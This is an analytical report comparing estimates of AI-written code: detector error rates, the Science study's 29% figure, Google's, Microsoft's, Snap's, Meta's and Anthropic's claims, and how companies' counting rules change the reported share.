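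Ispas and Nisioi trained GraphCodeBERT for a 2026 competition, and it scored 73 on a test set that included languages missing from its training data. Their CodeBERT version scored 74, placing them sixth out of 81 teams. It mislabelled 14% of the samples in C++ and Java, which it had been trained on, and 20% in JavaScript, which it had not.

These results are a good reason not to expect the study's classifier to be as accurate on Java or JavaScript as on Python. They cast less doubt on the 29%, because most of the human training examples were ordinary Python functions from GitHub, and the near-zero estimate for 2020 suggests that the mix of projects produced few unexpected false positives.

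**Code with mixed authorship.** Xu and colleagues found the sharpest drop in detector performance on files that combined human and AI code. The best existing detector they trained had an AUC between 0.945 and 0.963 when AI had written the whole file, about the same as the *Science* classifier. When AI had changed or filled in parts of a human-written file, its AUC fell to 0.647 in one test and 0.565 in another, not much better than guessing.

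Part of the problem was that each file got a single score, in which the human code outweighed the AI code. The *Science* study largely avoids this by judging single functions that are almost entirely new. But Xu and colleagues also blame the way a model working inside an existing file copies the names and layout around it, and this still applies to autocomplete. Even a function Copilot wrote in full may therefore have looked more human than the training examples.

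Identifying which lines AI wrote is even harder. *HybridCodeAuthorship* (2026) tests detectors on individual lines of code written partly by AI. Xu and colleagues put the best original score on this test at 56, and their own detector reached 62.5.

The *AICD Bench* results point in the opposite direction for mixed code, which is human-written code that a model has completed or rewritten. The best detector labelled 58% of the mixed samples as AI-written, 39% correctly as mixed and 2% as human. The *Science* classifier has no "mixed" label, so it may well count human-written functions that AI has tidied as AI-written. If five functions in a hundred were like this, and the classifier treated them like any other AI-written code, they would add five points to the AI share. That would be an error if the 29% means "written by AI", but arguably not if it means "written with substantial AI help".

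None of these results shows how often a detector recognises AI code that a person has edited, such as a function that a programmer pastes in from ChatGPT and then fixes. The mixed samples in *Droid* and *AICD Bench* are human code with AI changes added.

It is hard to test how often detectors wrongly flag recent human code, because nobody can be sure that a person wrote it. Researchers usually test on old code instead. Xu and colleagues ran their detector on 19,445 files from repositories created before 2022, and it flagged fewer than 1% of them. *AI Code in the Wild* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses human examples from 2008–2010, which makes the labels reliable but increases the risk of mistaking recent human code for AI-written code.

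*Droid* includes newer code and acknowledges that some of its "human" samples may have come from AI. To address this, it leaves out the 7% that its detector was least sure about. That probably removes some mislabelled code, but it could also remove human code that looks like AI code, which a test for false positives needs.

### Which way the 29% is likely to be wrong

The 29% is more likely to be too low than too high, if lightly edited AI code still counts as AI-written. Other companies' models, autocomplete and hand editing would all have made AI code harder to recognise, and accuracy was lower in the study's own tests on code outside the original examples. The true positive rate (the share of AI-written code correctly identified) has no equivalent of the 2020 check, because few commits in 2024 recorded that AI had written the code.

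The main reason to think the figure is too high is that the false positive rate may have risen since 2020. A rise of only four percentage points would lower the illustrative share to 25%. The abrupt rises after major AI releases are evidence against a gradual change in people's coding style as the cause. Human code tidied by AI is harder to rule out, because it could have become more common as the tools spread.

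A plausible range for the end of 2024 is about 25% to 40%, with the low thirties most likely. This range is a judgement based on the illustrative error rates, because nobody has measured the real rates on 2024 code.

Classifier error would have to be far larger to explain the gap with Google's 75%. With the same detected share of 31.8% and an FPR of 8%, the real share would be 75% only if the TPR were about 40%. Even with no false positives, the TPR would have to be about 42%. In either case, the classifier would miss well over half of all AI-written functions. Detectors can do that badly when a little AI code is mixed into a human file, but it is hard to see why they would on functions that are almost entirely new.

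## What companies claimed, and when

The study's data end in December 2024, almost sixteen months before Google announced its 75%. Coding tools changed a great deal in between, so the difference in dates could explain the gap even if both figures are accurate. Google and Microsoft also both gave figures within a few months of the end of 2024, and these can be compared with the study's.

Companies have made three kinds of statements about AI and code: shares of existing code written by AI, forecasts about code not yet written, and targets for what employees should do. News reports often list all three together, but only the shares can agree or conflict with the study's 29%.

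### Google

Google has published a series of figures for the share of its new code that AI generates. Sundar Pichai gave the first on a call with investors in October 2024. Futurism quotes the claim that AI generated "more than a quarter of all new code" at Google, which engineers then reviewed and accepted. Later accounts, such as The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by*, give this as 25%, which turns a minimum into an exact figure.

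In April 2025 Pichai put the share at around 30%, according to *Today, 75% Of All New Code At Google Is Now AI-Generated* (Kanchwala, 2026). A month later, a Google spokesperson put it at more than 30% in a New York Times article, which apicciano reposted in *At Amazon, coder jobs have begun to resemble warehouse work!* (2025). Google's announcement from Cloud Next, an event for its cloud customers, gave figures of 50% for autumn 2025 and 75% for April 2026.

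The wording changed over time. In May 2025 the article described code "suggested by AI and accepted by developers", which fits autocomplete. The April 2026 phrase, "AI-generated and approved by engineers", would also fit a whole pull request that an agent wrote and an engineer reviewed. The announcement doesn't explain how Google counts, so some of the rise from 30% to 75% could come from a change in method.

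The 75% from April seems to be the latest share Google has given. Pichai gave no percentage in his July 2026 remarks to investors, *Q2 2026 earnings call* (2026). He instead described a Chrome browser team that expected to finish a two-year job in three months. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) still used the April figure on 21 October. That same month, Pichai said the percentage had lost its relevance, as Fraga reported.

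Pichai offered other numbers instead. According to 龙's *谷歌CEO最新访谈*, a Chinese account of an October interview, Google's code output rose 30% in the four weeks after its developers got the Gemini 4 Argon model, and the rate at which they had to undo changes fell by about a third. (The Chinese text has code "sales" rather than output, evidently a slip.) Even if AI wrote all of the extra code, a 30% rise in output would raise an AI share of 75% only to 105 ÷ 130, or about 81%.

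### Microsoft

Microsoft's figure comes from a conversation on stage. On 29 April 2025 its chief executive, Satya Nadella, spoke with Mark Zuckerberg of Meta at LlamaCon, a Meta conference about its AI models. Crouse (2025), in *Microsoft CEO Nadella*, quotes the estimate as "maybe 20%, 30% of the code that is inside of our repos today". ("Repos" are repositories.)

Taken literally, Nadella's figure covers all of Microsoft's code, including code from decades before AI tools, but he more likely meant new code. The literal reading is hard to believe because, if a third of the code in Microsoft's repositories had been written since the tools arrived, AI would have had to write 75% of that third to reach 25% of the total. If only a quarter of the code were that recent, AI would have had to write all of it.

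Transcripts also differ by one word. In Crouse's version, Nadella goes on to say "and some of our projects are probably all written by software", a separate remark about projects written entirely by AI. The Verge Today's *Up to 30 percent of some Microsoft code is now written by* has "in some of our projects" instead, so the 20–30% applies only to those projects and the share for the whole company could be lower. The Verge Today adds that it isn't clear how Microsoft measures the figure or how much code it covers. Nadella's estimate includes a "maybe", a "probably" and a ten-point range, so it can support a comparison but is too imprecise to be the only basis for one.

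### Snap and Amazon

Snap, the company behind the messaging app Snapchat, said on 15 April 2026 that AI generates at least 65% of its new code. It announced about 1,000 job cuts the same day. Many reports connect the two, but the staff memo, *Organizational Changes at Snap* (Spiegel, 2026), credits AI with reducing repetitive work and gives no share of code. According to The Slop, a minor news site, the figure appeared in Snap's presentation to investors.

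In the article that apicciano reposted, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, says using AI to upgrade old software saved "the equivalent of 4,500 developer-years". This figure measures time, and it can't be converted into a share of code without knowing how much code the upgrades changed and how much other code Amazon's programmers wrote.

An Amazon engineer in the same article comes closer to describing the share of code that AI writes. The engineer's team was about half its former size, but managers expected it to produce roughly the same amount of code by using AI. If each remaining engineer wrote as much by hand as before, AI would have to write about half of the team's code. But the engineers may also have worked faster or longer, in which case AI would write less. One team's experience also can't be generalized to a company of Amazon's size.

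The table lists the shares in order of date.

| Date | Speaker | Claim | Code covered | Occasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Pichai, Google | "more than a quarter" | All new code | Call with investors |
| April 2025 | Pichai, Google | Around 30% | New code | Public remarks |
| April 2025 | Nadella, Microsoft | "maybe 20%, 30%" | Code "inside of our repos", or in some projects | LlamaCon |
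| May 2025 | Google spokesperson | More than 30% | "the company's code" | New York Times article |
| Autumn 2025 | Pichai, Google | "50% last fall" | All new code | Cloud Next, looking back from April 2026 |
| April 2026 | Snap | At least 65% | New code | Presentation to investors |
| April 2026 | Pichai, Google | "75% of all new code" | All new code | Cloud Next |

### Forecasts and Meta's targets

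Most of the AI coding figures attributed to Meta are forecasts or targets. In January 2025 Zuckerberg predicted on Joe Rogan's podcast that Meta would have AI as good as a mid-level engineer by the end of the year, according to Briefly's *Meta is monitoring how much employees use AI*. The same month, Fortune (2025) reported his plan for an "AI engineer" that would start contributing code to Meta's research and development. Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, has predicted that AI will generate 95% of all code within five years. These predictions are not evidence of how much code AI was writing when they were made.

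Meta's targets are easier to mistake for shares of AI-written code because they contain precise percentages. Briefly's *Meta is pushing employees to use AI, and this doc shows how* quotes several targets from an internal document that Business Insider obtained.

| Group at Meta | Target | What the percentage counts |
|---|---|---|
| Creation organisation, first half of 2026 | 65% of engineers write more than 75% of their committed code using AI | Engineers |
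| Scalable Machine Learning, February 2026 | 50% to 80% AI-assisted code | Code |
| Central product organisations | 55% of code changes "Agent-Assisted" | Changes |
| Mid- to senior-level engineers | 80% adopt AI tools | Engineers |

Meta's creation organisation works on the company's core products, including Facebook and WhatsApp, according to People Matters' *Meta sets AI coding targets, with some teams aiming for 75% usage*. Its target combines a share of engineers (65%) with a share of the code each of them writes using AI (75%), and neither is AI's share of the organisation's code. If every engineer wrote the same amount of code, 65% of them just met the target and the rest never used AI, the engineers would write about 49% of the organisation's code (0.65 × 0.75) using AI. The organisation would also meet the target if its engineers wrote 100% of their code using AI. Even the 49% may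 overstate what AI wrote, since an engineer can write code "using AI" and still type much of it.

Semafor summarised Meta's targets by saying only that the company "targets similar levels by midyear", directly after giving Google's 75%. A reader would naturally take that to mean 75% of Meta's code. The figures are easy to confuse because 75% is both Google's share of new code and part of the target for Meta's creation organisation, while 65% is both Snap's share of new code and the proportion of engineers in Meta's target.

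A target is not evidence that anyone is measuring the result. A senior engineering manager wrote of the 50–80% goal in Meta's Scalable Machine Learning group, "We are not tracking this via metrics." Meta does track some use of AI. According to Briefly, it uses dashboards, games and badges to encourage employees to use the tools, and Google monitors how many extra hours of productivity its engineers gain from AI each week.

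### How a target can raise the share

Targets can change the code as well as the publicity. Suppose an engineer merges 20 changes a month, an agent helps with 8 of them, and the company wants agents to assist with 55%. The engineer is at 40% and could reach the target in several ways:

- The engineer could give the agent three more of the 20 changes to write. AI would then have assisted with 11 of 20, or 55%, and would have written more of the code.
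- The engineer could write those three changes by hand and ask the agent to add a comment to each. If the company counts any help from an agent, this also gives 55%, although AI has written almost no extra code.
- The engineer could split each of the agent's 8 changes into two smaller ones. The agent would have assisted with 16 of 28 changes, or 57%, and would have written exactly the same code as before.

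Only the first of these raises the AI share of lines. But an engineer can inflate that share by accepting 60 lines from an agent where 30 would have done the job. Measures become less reliable once people have a target to meet, a problem economists call Goodhart's law.

A target can also lead people to use AI where they otherwise wouldn't. Mann's *How Meta Plans to Close the Gap with Anthropic and OpenAI* reports that Meta vice president Maher Saba asked engineers across the company to make at least one code change a week with MetaCode, Meta's own coding agent, to help improve the company's models. An engineer who merges five changes a week would make 20% of them AI-assisted just by following the request, whether or not MetaCode was the best tool for the job.

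Code written under such a request is still AI-written, so a share that includes it can be accurate, but that share is weaker evidence that programmers find the tools useful. The *Science* study has less of this problem because most developers in its sample had no employer setting AI targets for their public Python projects, at least in 2024.

### The figures at the same date

The study's 29% is for the last quarter of 2024. Google reported "more than a quarter" in October 2024 and around 30% in April 2025. Assuming steady growth from 25% to 30%, Google would have been at about 27% at the end of December, two points below the study's figure. Microsoft gave a range of 20–30% in April 2025, and the study's figure is near the top of that range.

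The study's and the companies' figures were roughly similar when they covered roughly the same period. The figures that seem to contradict each other are from different dates, which explains most of the apparent discrepancy between the study and Google.

The 46-point gap between the study's 29% and Google's 75% is the difference between their figures at the end of 2024 plus the growth Google reported afterwards. The table divides the gap using three possible values for Google's share at the end of 2024.

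| Google's share, end of 2024 | Google minus the study, end of 2024 | Google's growth to April 2026 | Total gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | −4 points | +50 points | 46 points |
| 27% | −2 points | +48 points | 46 points |
| 30% | +1 point | +45 points | 46 points |

Reported growth at Google accounts for essentially the whole gap in every row. Classifier errors make little difference to this result. If the true share on public GitHub was 33% at the end of 2024, the gap shrinks to 42 points, which is less than Google's growth. If the true share was 25%, the gap is 50 points, and Google's growth from 27% accounts for 48 of them.

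The calculation assumes that Google measured AI-written code the same way throughout. If Google adopted a broader definition in 2025, part of the apparent growth comes from that change. The calculation also leaves out Anthropic, whose share of more than 80% would need a separate starting point.

The AI-written share of public US code may not have stayed at 29%. If it had kept growing by roughly ten points a year, it would have reached about 42% by April 2026, 33 points below Google's figure. On this assumption, 13 points of the original 46-point gap come from comparing figures from different dates, and the other 33 come from Google pulling ahead of public GitHub.

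Ten points a year is probably too slow for this period. Google's share of AI-written code also grew at about that rate at first, rising some five points between October 2024 and April 2025. It then rose about 20 points by autumn 2025 and another 25 by April 2026. Coding agents spread during those twelve months, and developers on public GitHub could use them too. If adoption there sped up half as much as at Google, the gap between the two on the same date would be well under 33 points. Measuring that gap would require data on public code from 2026.

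### What the study takes from the companies

Daniotti and colleagues use this agreement as evidence that public Python code can stand in for other code. In the journal version, they write that their results "closely align with estimates of adoption rates from other contexts and may generalize".

The June 2025 preprint compares the estimate with figures for Microsoft and Google, while the journal article names Microsoft and Amazon. For Amazon, the journal article cites the New York Times piece on Amazon's programmers. In apicciano's repost of that piece, the only figure for the share of code written by AI is the Google spokesperson's "more than 30%". "Amazon" is therefore probably a mistake for "Google", and the comparison itself hasn't changed.

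The sources for both companies date from April and May 2025, close enough to the study's data for a fair comparison. They were out of date by the time *Science* accepted the article on 29 December 2025, since Google's share had reached 50% that autumn. On publication day, Google's latest figure was 21 points above the study's 29%, so the two were no longer remarkably similar.

The Science study's classifier used no company data, but that does not make the study an independent confirmation of the companies' figures. The study measured public Python, so it can check Google's figure only if AI wrote about the same share of Google's private code as of public Python. The main numerical evidence for that is the match between the study and the company figures, and using the match as evidence assumes that the company figures are right.

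Suppose AI wrote 15% of Google's new code in late 2024 and Google reached "more than a quarter" by counting generously. The classifier's estimate for public GitHub would still have been 29%, and the two published figures would have matched just as closely. The match could therefore mean that both figures are accurate and the two kinds of code are alike, but it is equally consistent with Google having overstated its share and public GitHub happening to have a higher share of AI-written code than Google.

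The agreement is still some evidence for Google's figure, because the study would have given outsiders reason to question a claim of 80% in October 2024. But the study can't show whether a claim of 27% was accurate or inflated, and it has no bearing on the later figures of 50% and 75%. Checking Google's figures would require evidence about its own code, such as an outside audit of a sample.

### Who gains from a high figure

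Google, Microsoft, Amazon and OpenAI all sell AI coding tools, so a high share of AI-written code inside the company is good advertising. Google gave its 75% figure in a part of the Cloud Next announcement about being "customer zero" for its own technology, meaning that it uses its products before its customers do. The same part promotes Antigravity, its platform for building software with agents. The figure may include code written with a competitor's tool. The Decoder notes that some Google DeepMind employees may use Anthropic's Claude Code, though Google's engineers mostly use Gemini.

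Some of these claims were also addressed to investors. *Over 25% of Google's code is now written by AI* (McKenna, 2024) set Google's first figure against complaints that technology companies were "blowing AI smoke" on earnings calls to justify their spending. Pichai opened the remarks that contained the figure by telling investors that the company's long-term investment in AI was paying off (Pichai, 2024). Fortune reported that Meta planned to spend between $60 billion and $65 billion in 2025, up from at most $40 billion the year before. Channel Insider's *Mark Zuckerberg Says AI Is Accelerating Software Development at Meta* describes faster coding as one of the early returns that Zuckerberg has presented to investors, but notes that Meta hasn't disclosed how much development time AI has saved.

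A company that doesn't sell coding tools can still benefit from reporting a high figure. Before Snap announced its job cuts, the investment firm Irenic Capital Management had publicly urged it to eliminate about 1,000 roles, according to The Next Web's *Snap cuts 1,000 jobs as Spiegel bets AI can do the work* (2026). Snap's shares rose about 8% after the announcement. A claim that AI generates at least 65% of new code helps persuade investors that the remaining staff can handle the work.

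These interests are a reason to expect flattering definitions more than invented numbers. A company has no need to lie if it can honestly report anything from 25% to 80% depending on what it counts. Lying to investors also carries legal risk. Standard warnings, such as the statement near the start of Alphabet's *2025 Q3 Earnings Call* (2025) that "actual results could differ materially", protect companies' forecasts but offer little protection for false statements about code already written. Pichai also played down the percentage in October 2026, which would be odd if Google cared only about sounding impressive, though a company at 75% or more has little room left for impressive increases.

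The companies have a strong argument against critics who cite the *Science* study, because outsiders can't see their private code. Measurements of public Python code from 2024 can't show that Google's figure for its own code in 2026 is wrong. Google has the code, the records of its tools and the engineers who approved the changes.

The same fact prevents outsiders from confirming the figure. Semafor called the timescales in Google's announcement "pretty impossible to fact-check", and the 75% is no easier to verify. Google could make verification easier without releasing private code by publishing its counting rule and letting an auditor apply it to a random sample of changes. Outsiders could also run a classifier on the software that Google develops in public, including Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, but this would test the figure only on code that Google has chosen to publish.

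## How a company decides that AI wrote a line

Google hasn't published the rule behind its 75%, but its engineers have described an earlier measure in detail. Several makers of coding tools also document their measures. Some measures use characters recorded as they enter the editor, and others use the lines that reach the merged code. A company can also count the commits or pull requests that carry an AI mark, or ask its engineers for an estimate.

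### Accepted characters against typed characters

A code editor can record how each character arrived. In June 2024, Chandra and Tabachnyk (2024), in *AI in software engineering at Google*, gave this formula for the company's internal autocomplete tool:

AI share = accepted characters ÷ (accepted characters + typed characters)

Suppose a programmer types `total = pr` and accepts the suggestion `ice * (1 + tax_rate)`. The AI share is 67%, because the programmer typed 10 characters and accepted 20. It would be 67% even if the programmer had been about to type exactly those 20 characters.

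By this formula, AI supplied 50% of code characters at Google. Four months later, Pichai told investors that AI generated more than a quarter of new code. AI use at Google is unlikely to have halved in that time, so the two figures almost certainly measure different things.

The most likely explanation is pasted code, which the 2024 formula leaves out. Programmers paste a great deal, often from elsewhere in the same project. *Achieving Productivity Gains with AI-based IDE features* (Tabachnyk, Shu and colleagues, 2026) describes a later version of the measure that adds pasted characters to the denominator, except for whole-file pastes and pastes of 1,000 characters or more. Over four weeks in March 2025, this version gave an AI share of 28.7%, compared with 70.6% for the same data without the pastes.

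Those two percentages are enough to calculate how much Google's engineers typed and pasted for every 100 characters they accepted from AI. The second row of the table shows how much they would have had to paste in 2024 to turn 50% into 25%.

| | Accepted | Typed | Pasted | AI share without pastes | AI share with pastes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025, from the published percentages | 100 | 42 | 207 | 70.6% | 28.7% |
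| 2024, if pastes explain the difference | 100 | 100 | 200 | 50% | 25% |

The explanation requires almost the same amount of pasting in 2024 as in March 2025, which makes it plausible, but Google hasn't confirmed it. If it is right, the choice of denominator also changes how fast AI seems to be advancing, because the share rose by about 20 points between the two dates with pastes excluded and by less than four with them included.

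The 25% was more likely a share of the code itself than a share of the changes that included AI suggestions, though Pichai's later description leaves some doubt. In Alphabet's *2025 Q1 Earnings Call* (2025), Pichai recalled it as the part of checked-in code that "involves people accepting AI-suggested solutions", and said it was now "well over 30%". Taken literally, this could mean the share of changes in which someone accepted at least one suggestion. But engineers were accepting about as many characters as they typed, so nearly every change would have included a suggestion and the figure would have been far above 25%.

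The published formula for the character measure subtracts nothing when a programmer accepts 200 characters and then deletes 150. It also treats all pastes alike, so code copied from a chatbot in a browser lowers the AI share. The share can also rise without the model getting better at writing code. Tabachnyk and colleagues raised the share by a relative 41% by storing and reusing recent suggestions, which let the tool show more of them in time to be useful.

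### What Google has disclosed about the 75%

Google didn't say in its April 2026 announcement whether the 75% is a share of characters, lines or whole changes. It also didn't say whether the total includes pasted code, or how it counts AI code that an engineer edits. Fortune (2025) called the earlier 30% figure "fuzzy" for similar reasons.

The wording has also changed. Computer Weekly quotes Alphabet's chief financial officer, Anat Ashkenazi, as saying in February 2026 that "coding agents" wrote about 50% of the company's code. Google's announcement gives the same percentage for the previous autumn but attributes it to AI in general, which would include autocomplete. If Ashkenazi's figure was current, the share then rose 25 points in under three months, but she may equally have been repeating the autumn figure.

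Leaving out pastes can't explain the rise in Google's figure from 30% to 50%. Google could have reported about 70% that way as early as March 2025. The measure without pastes had passed 70% by that autumn, so switching to it would have produced a figure much higher than 50%. Google could have switched between autumn 2025 and April 2026, but it presents the 75% as "up from 50% last fall", which implies that it counted the same way both times.

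Google may also have started counting code from agents. Cognition, which makes the AI code editor Windsurf, started doing so in its own measure. Cognition's *Percentage of Code Written* describes Windsurf's share of the new bytes (roughly, characters) still present when a programmer commits. Bytes from AI suggestions count for Windsurf, and bytes the programmer types, including corrections to AI code, count for the programmer. Large pastes and file moves count for neither.

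Until June 2025, Cognition did not count code written by Windsurf's agent, and most customers' share of AI-written code was 30% to 50%. When it added the agent's code, the shares rose sharply overnight. It now tells customers to expect 85% or more.

For example, suppose a team's new code contains 40 bytes from autocomplete, 60 typed bytes and 900 bytes from an agent. Leaving out the agent's code gives an AI share of 40 ÷ 100, or 40%. Including it raises the share to 940 ÷ 1,000, or 94%. The second figure describes the code better because the first ignores nine-tenths of it. If Google made a similar change, its 75% could still be accurate.

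### Matching merged lines to tool logs

Counting what enters the editor includes code that nobody keeps. A company can avoid this by starting from merged code and working backwards. Anthropic documents a method of this kind for companies that use its agent, Claude Code. When someone merges a pull request, the software goes through five steps:

1. It extracts the lines that the pull request adds.
2. It finds the Claude Code sessions that edited the same files, from 21 days before the merge to 2 days after it.
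3. It normalises the lines by trimming extra spaces, making quotation marks uniform and converting capitals to lower case.
4. It compares the added lines with what Claude Code wrote in those sessions.
5. It totals the matching lines and all the lines.

Normalising keeps trivial changes from hiding a match. If Claude Code writes `Label = 'Total'` and a formatting program changes the quotation marks and indentation, both versions become `label = "total"`. But if a team takes a month to review a function that the agent wrote on the first day, the function falls outside the 21-day limit and doesn't count as AI-written. The two days after the merge presumably allow for records that arrive late, since a session after the merge can't have written the merged code.

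Anthropic excludes lines with three or fewer characters and lines that contain only brackets or trivial punctuation. It also excludes files generated by conventional software, such as lock files, which list the exact versions of other software that a project uses and can run to thousands of lines. Counting those lines could distort the AI share, lowering it if they were treated as human-written or raising it if they were treated as AI-written because an agent ran the command that produced them.

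If a programmer changes more than 20% of a piece of AI code, Anthropic doesn't attribute it to Claude Code. Anthropic doesn't explain in its documentation how it measures the change, or whether the 20% applies to a line or a longer passage.

Anthropic calls the results "deliberately conservative" and says they underestimate Claude Code's effect. They miss a lot of AI code because code from other companies' tools counts as not written by Claude Code. They can also overcount Claude Code's lines. If Claude Code wrote `return result` somewhere in a file and a person later typed the same line elsewhere in it, a comparison of text alone could attribute both lines to Claude Code.

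Cursor, another AI code editor, also matches lines, though in a different way. According to Cursor's *Usage Analytics*, the editor keeps a signature (or fingerprint) of every line that its autocomplete tool or agent suggests, then later compares these signatures with the lines in the same programmer's commits. It labels any line without a match "Other", a category that can include typed code, pastes and code from competing AI tools. In the data that companies can download, the "non-AI" lines are the total minus the lines matched to Cursor, according to Cursor's *AI Code Tracking API*.

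Automatic formatting can break Cursor's matches, which lowers the share, but Cursor also leaves out commits with no AI lines, which raises it. In May 2026, a user called Reprovoid asked in *Cursor analytics not showing up if A.I is not used* why some commits were missing from the dashboard, and a Cursor employee replied that the company filters them out deliberately. Suppose a programmer makes two commits of 100 lines each, one with 60 AI lines and one with none. AI wrote 30% of the code, but the dashboard would show 60%. Reprovoid objected that managers were using the figures and getting a skewed picture.

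Cursor has also changed its calculation. When a customer reported different values in the forum thread *Dashboard AI Share of Committed Code metrics changed*, the company replied that it had refined the method, so figures for past periods might look different. Two reports on the same month's code can therefore give different figures.

Tool logs also count lines that an agent wrote but nobody merged, so dividing those counts by merged lines can overstate AI's share. Anthropic's *Claude Code Analytics API* includes a sample record in which the agent added 1,543 lines in a day. If the programmer merged 1,000 lines that day, the calculation would give an AI share of 154%.

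### Marks on commits and pull requests

Counting commits or pull requests that carry a sign of AI help is simpler. Datadog, which sells tools for monitoring software, identifies AI-assisted commits from co-author lines and other information about the author. If three of the ten commits in a failed release had AI help, Datadog attributes 30% of the failure to AI, regardless of how much code each commit changed.

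Anthropic's dashboard counts pull requests as well as lines. A pull request counts as "with Claude Code" if it contains at least one line Claude Code wrote. If a team merged ten pull requests of 100 lines, each with one AI-written line, its AI share would be 100% by pull requests and 1% by lines.

### Engineers' own estimates

Companies without good logs can ask their engineers. The software company Sonar surveyed 1,149 people who write code or manage developers. On average, respondents estimated that AI had "generated or significantly assisted" 42% of the code they committed or contributed in 2025, according to EconoTimes.

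People can count code that logs don't record, such as a function copied from a chat window. But few keep a tally, and each person has to decide how much help counts as "significantly assisted". An average of people's answers also isn't the same as AI's share of the code. If one engineer writes 1,000 lines, 10% of them with AI, and another writes 100 lines, 90% of them with AI, the average of their percentages is 50%, but AI's share of their combined code is 190 ÷ 1,100, or 17%.

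### One pull request, seven results

Suppose a pull request adds 100 lines of equal length:

- A coding agent wrote 40, and the programmer left them unchanged.
- The agent wrote another 20, which the programmer then heavily rewrote.
- The programmer accepted 15 from autocomplete.
- The programmer typed 15.
- A conventional code generator, which follows fixed rules and involves no AI, produced 10.

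The table applies seven counting rules to these lines.

| What counts as AI | What it is divided by | AI share |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged agent lines | All lines | 40 of 100 = 40% |
| Unchanged agent lines | All lines except generated ones | 40 of 90 = 44% |
| Unchanged agent and autocomplete lines | All lines | 55 of 100 = 55% |
| Everything accepted from AI, even if later rewritten | Everything accepted or typed, including the rewriting | 75 of 110 = 68% |
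| AI text that survives in the final code | AI and typed text in the final code | 65 of 90 = 72% |
| Every line that began with AI | All lines except generated ones | 75 of 90 = 83% |
| The whole pull request, because it contains AI code | The pull request | 100% |

Claude Code's line count would give roughly the 44% in the second row if the autocomplete came from another company's tool and the generated lines were in a file that Anthropic excludes. Cursor's method would give about 55% if both the agent and the autocomplete were its own, because the generated lines would go into "Other".

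The 68% comes from Google's 2024 formula, extended to agents, on the assumption that the programmer retyped all 20 rewritten lines. The formula then counts both the AI's discarded version and the replacement, so the total is 110 lines for a pull request that adds only 100. Cognition's rules would give 72% if half the text in the rewritten lines survived.

Removing the generated lines here only raises the share from 40% to 44%. How the company counts autocomplete and rewritten lines matters much more, and marking the whole pull request removes all detail about individual lines.

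### Written by AI, or with its help

Much of that range comes from whether a company counts only code written by AI or also code written with its help, such as lines that a person has substantially reworked. In the example, with the generated lines removed, AI wrote 55 of 90 lines (61%) and wrote or helped with 75 (83%). The 22-point gap consists of the 20 lines that the programmer rewrote. In a team that rarely edits AI code, the two shares would be almost equal.

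Companies don't use the phrases consistently. Anthropic's *Understand Claude Code’s impact with contribution metrics* describes its counts as code and pull requests "with Claude Code assistance". A line counts only if it closely matches what the agent wrote, so "assistance" is a modest description of those lines. The word is generous for pull requests, which need only one such line to count. Google's "AI-generated and approved by engineers" suggests that AI wrote the code, but without a rule for edited code, readers can't tell whether the 20 rewritten lines would count.

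Companies could avoid much of this ambiguity by reporting mixed code separately. Agent Trace, a proposed standard format for recording who wrote each part of a file, labels each part as AI, human, mixed or unknown, according to the technical site Starlog. With the generated lines removed, the pull request would be 61% AI, 22% mixed and 17% human. A reader could then calculate the AI share with mixed code (83%) or without it (61%), instead of guessing which one the company had chosen.

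### Dictated, moved and corrected code

Even with clear labels, some code is hard to classify.

**A person makes the design decisions and AI writes the code.** Google's Transform Code tool edits code in response to written instructions, which average 37 characters. Tabachnyk and colleagues give "add tests" and "log undoStack length" as examples. The first leaves open what to test and how. The second specifies which value to record, so the programmer has already made most of the decisions. Counting accepted characters and matching lines both treat the resulting code the same way in either case.

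Both methods record where the text came from, which is sensible to measure but doesn't show who solved the problem.

**AI moves existing code.** Suppose an agent moves 200 old, human-written lines into a new file and writes 20 new ones, while a programmer types another 20. Git, the system most programmers use to record changes, may show all 240 lines as added.

If the moved lines count as the agent's, the AI share is 220 of 240, or 92%. If they still count as human, it is 20 of 240, or 8%. Leaving them out gives 20 of 40, or 50%. The last option makes the most sense for a share of new code, because the moved lines aren't new.

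Cognition leaves large file moves out of its count. Anthropic lists no exception for moved code, so lines that Claude Code writes out again in a new place could match its logs and count as AI-written. Cursor credits its tools with deletions as well as additions, so a moved line could count twice. These differences matter most for teams that use agents to reorganise old programs.

**AI writes code that a person corrects.** An agent might write this line, which returns only the tax when it should return the full price:

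```python
return price * tax_rate
```

The programmer changes it to:

```python
return price * (1 + tax_rate)
```

The correction adds six characters to a line of 23, a difference of more than 20%. If Anthropic applies its limit to single lines, this one no longer counts as AI-written, but it still counts if the limit applies to a 20-line function, because the change is then far below the limit. Cognition would credit 23 bytes to the AI and six to the programmer. In a forum thread called *AI Code Tracking API's Core Data Mechanism*, a Cursor customer asked how the company classifies an AI line after a person edits it. An employee confirmed that Cursor tracks such edits, but nobody in the thread answered the question about classification.

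A small correction can be important and still hardly affect the AI share under any of these rules. For example, changing `age > 18` to `age >= 18` would add only one character, but it can decide whether a program works for 18-year-old users.

Line matching may also treat people and agents differently. If a person rewrites enough of an agent's line, the line no longer counts as AI-written. But when an agent makes a small correction to a person's line, it usually rewrites the whole line, and Git records it as new. Anthropic's documentation has no 20% rule for that case, so the agent could get credit for a line that is almost entirely the person's work.

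## Anthropic's several figures for its own code

Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, have given several figures for how much of the company's code AI writes. In autumn 2025 Amodei put the share at up to 90%, while an outside researcher estimated about 50%. In June 2026 Anthropic gave two figures in one article, more than 80% and "90% or more". Each pair of figures describes the same company at about the same time, so the difference must come from what people counted and how carefully they counted.

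### The forecast of March 2025

In a March 2025 interview, Amodei predicted that AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" within three to six months. He said that in twelve months it might be writing "essentially all of the code", though programmers would still have to decide what a program should do and make the main design choices.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, checked the forecast seven months later in *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* (2025). He notes that Amodei didn't say whose code he meant. The forecast was wrong for programmers as a whole, since even Google put the AI-written share of its code at only 50% that autumn. Greenblatt therefore chose the more charitable reading, that Amodei meant Anthropic's own code.

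The forecast was ambitious even on that reading. Anthropic later reported that Claude's share of the company's merged code was in the "low single digits" before the first preview of Claude Code in February 2025, so Amodei was predicting a rise of more than 80 percentage points in half a year.

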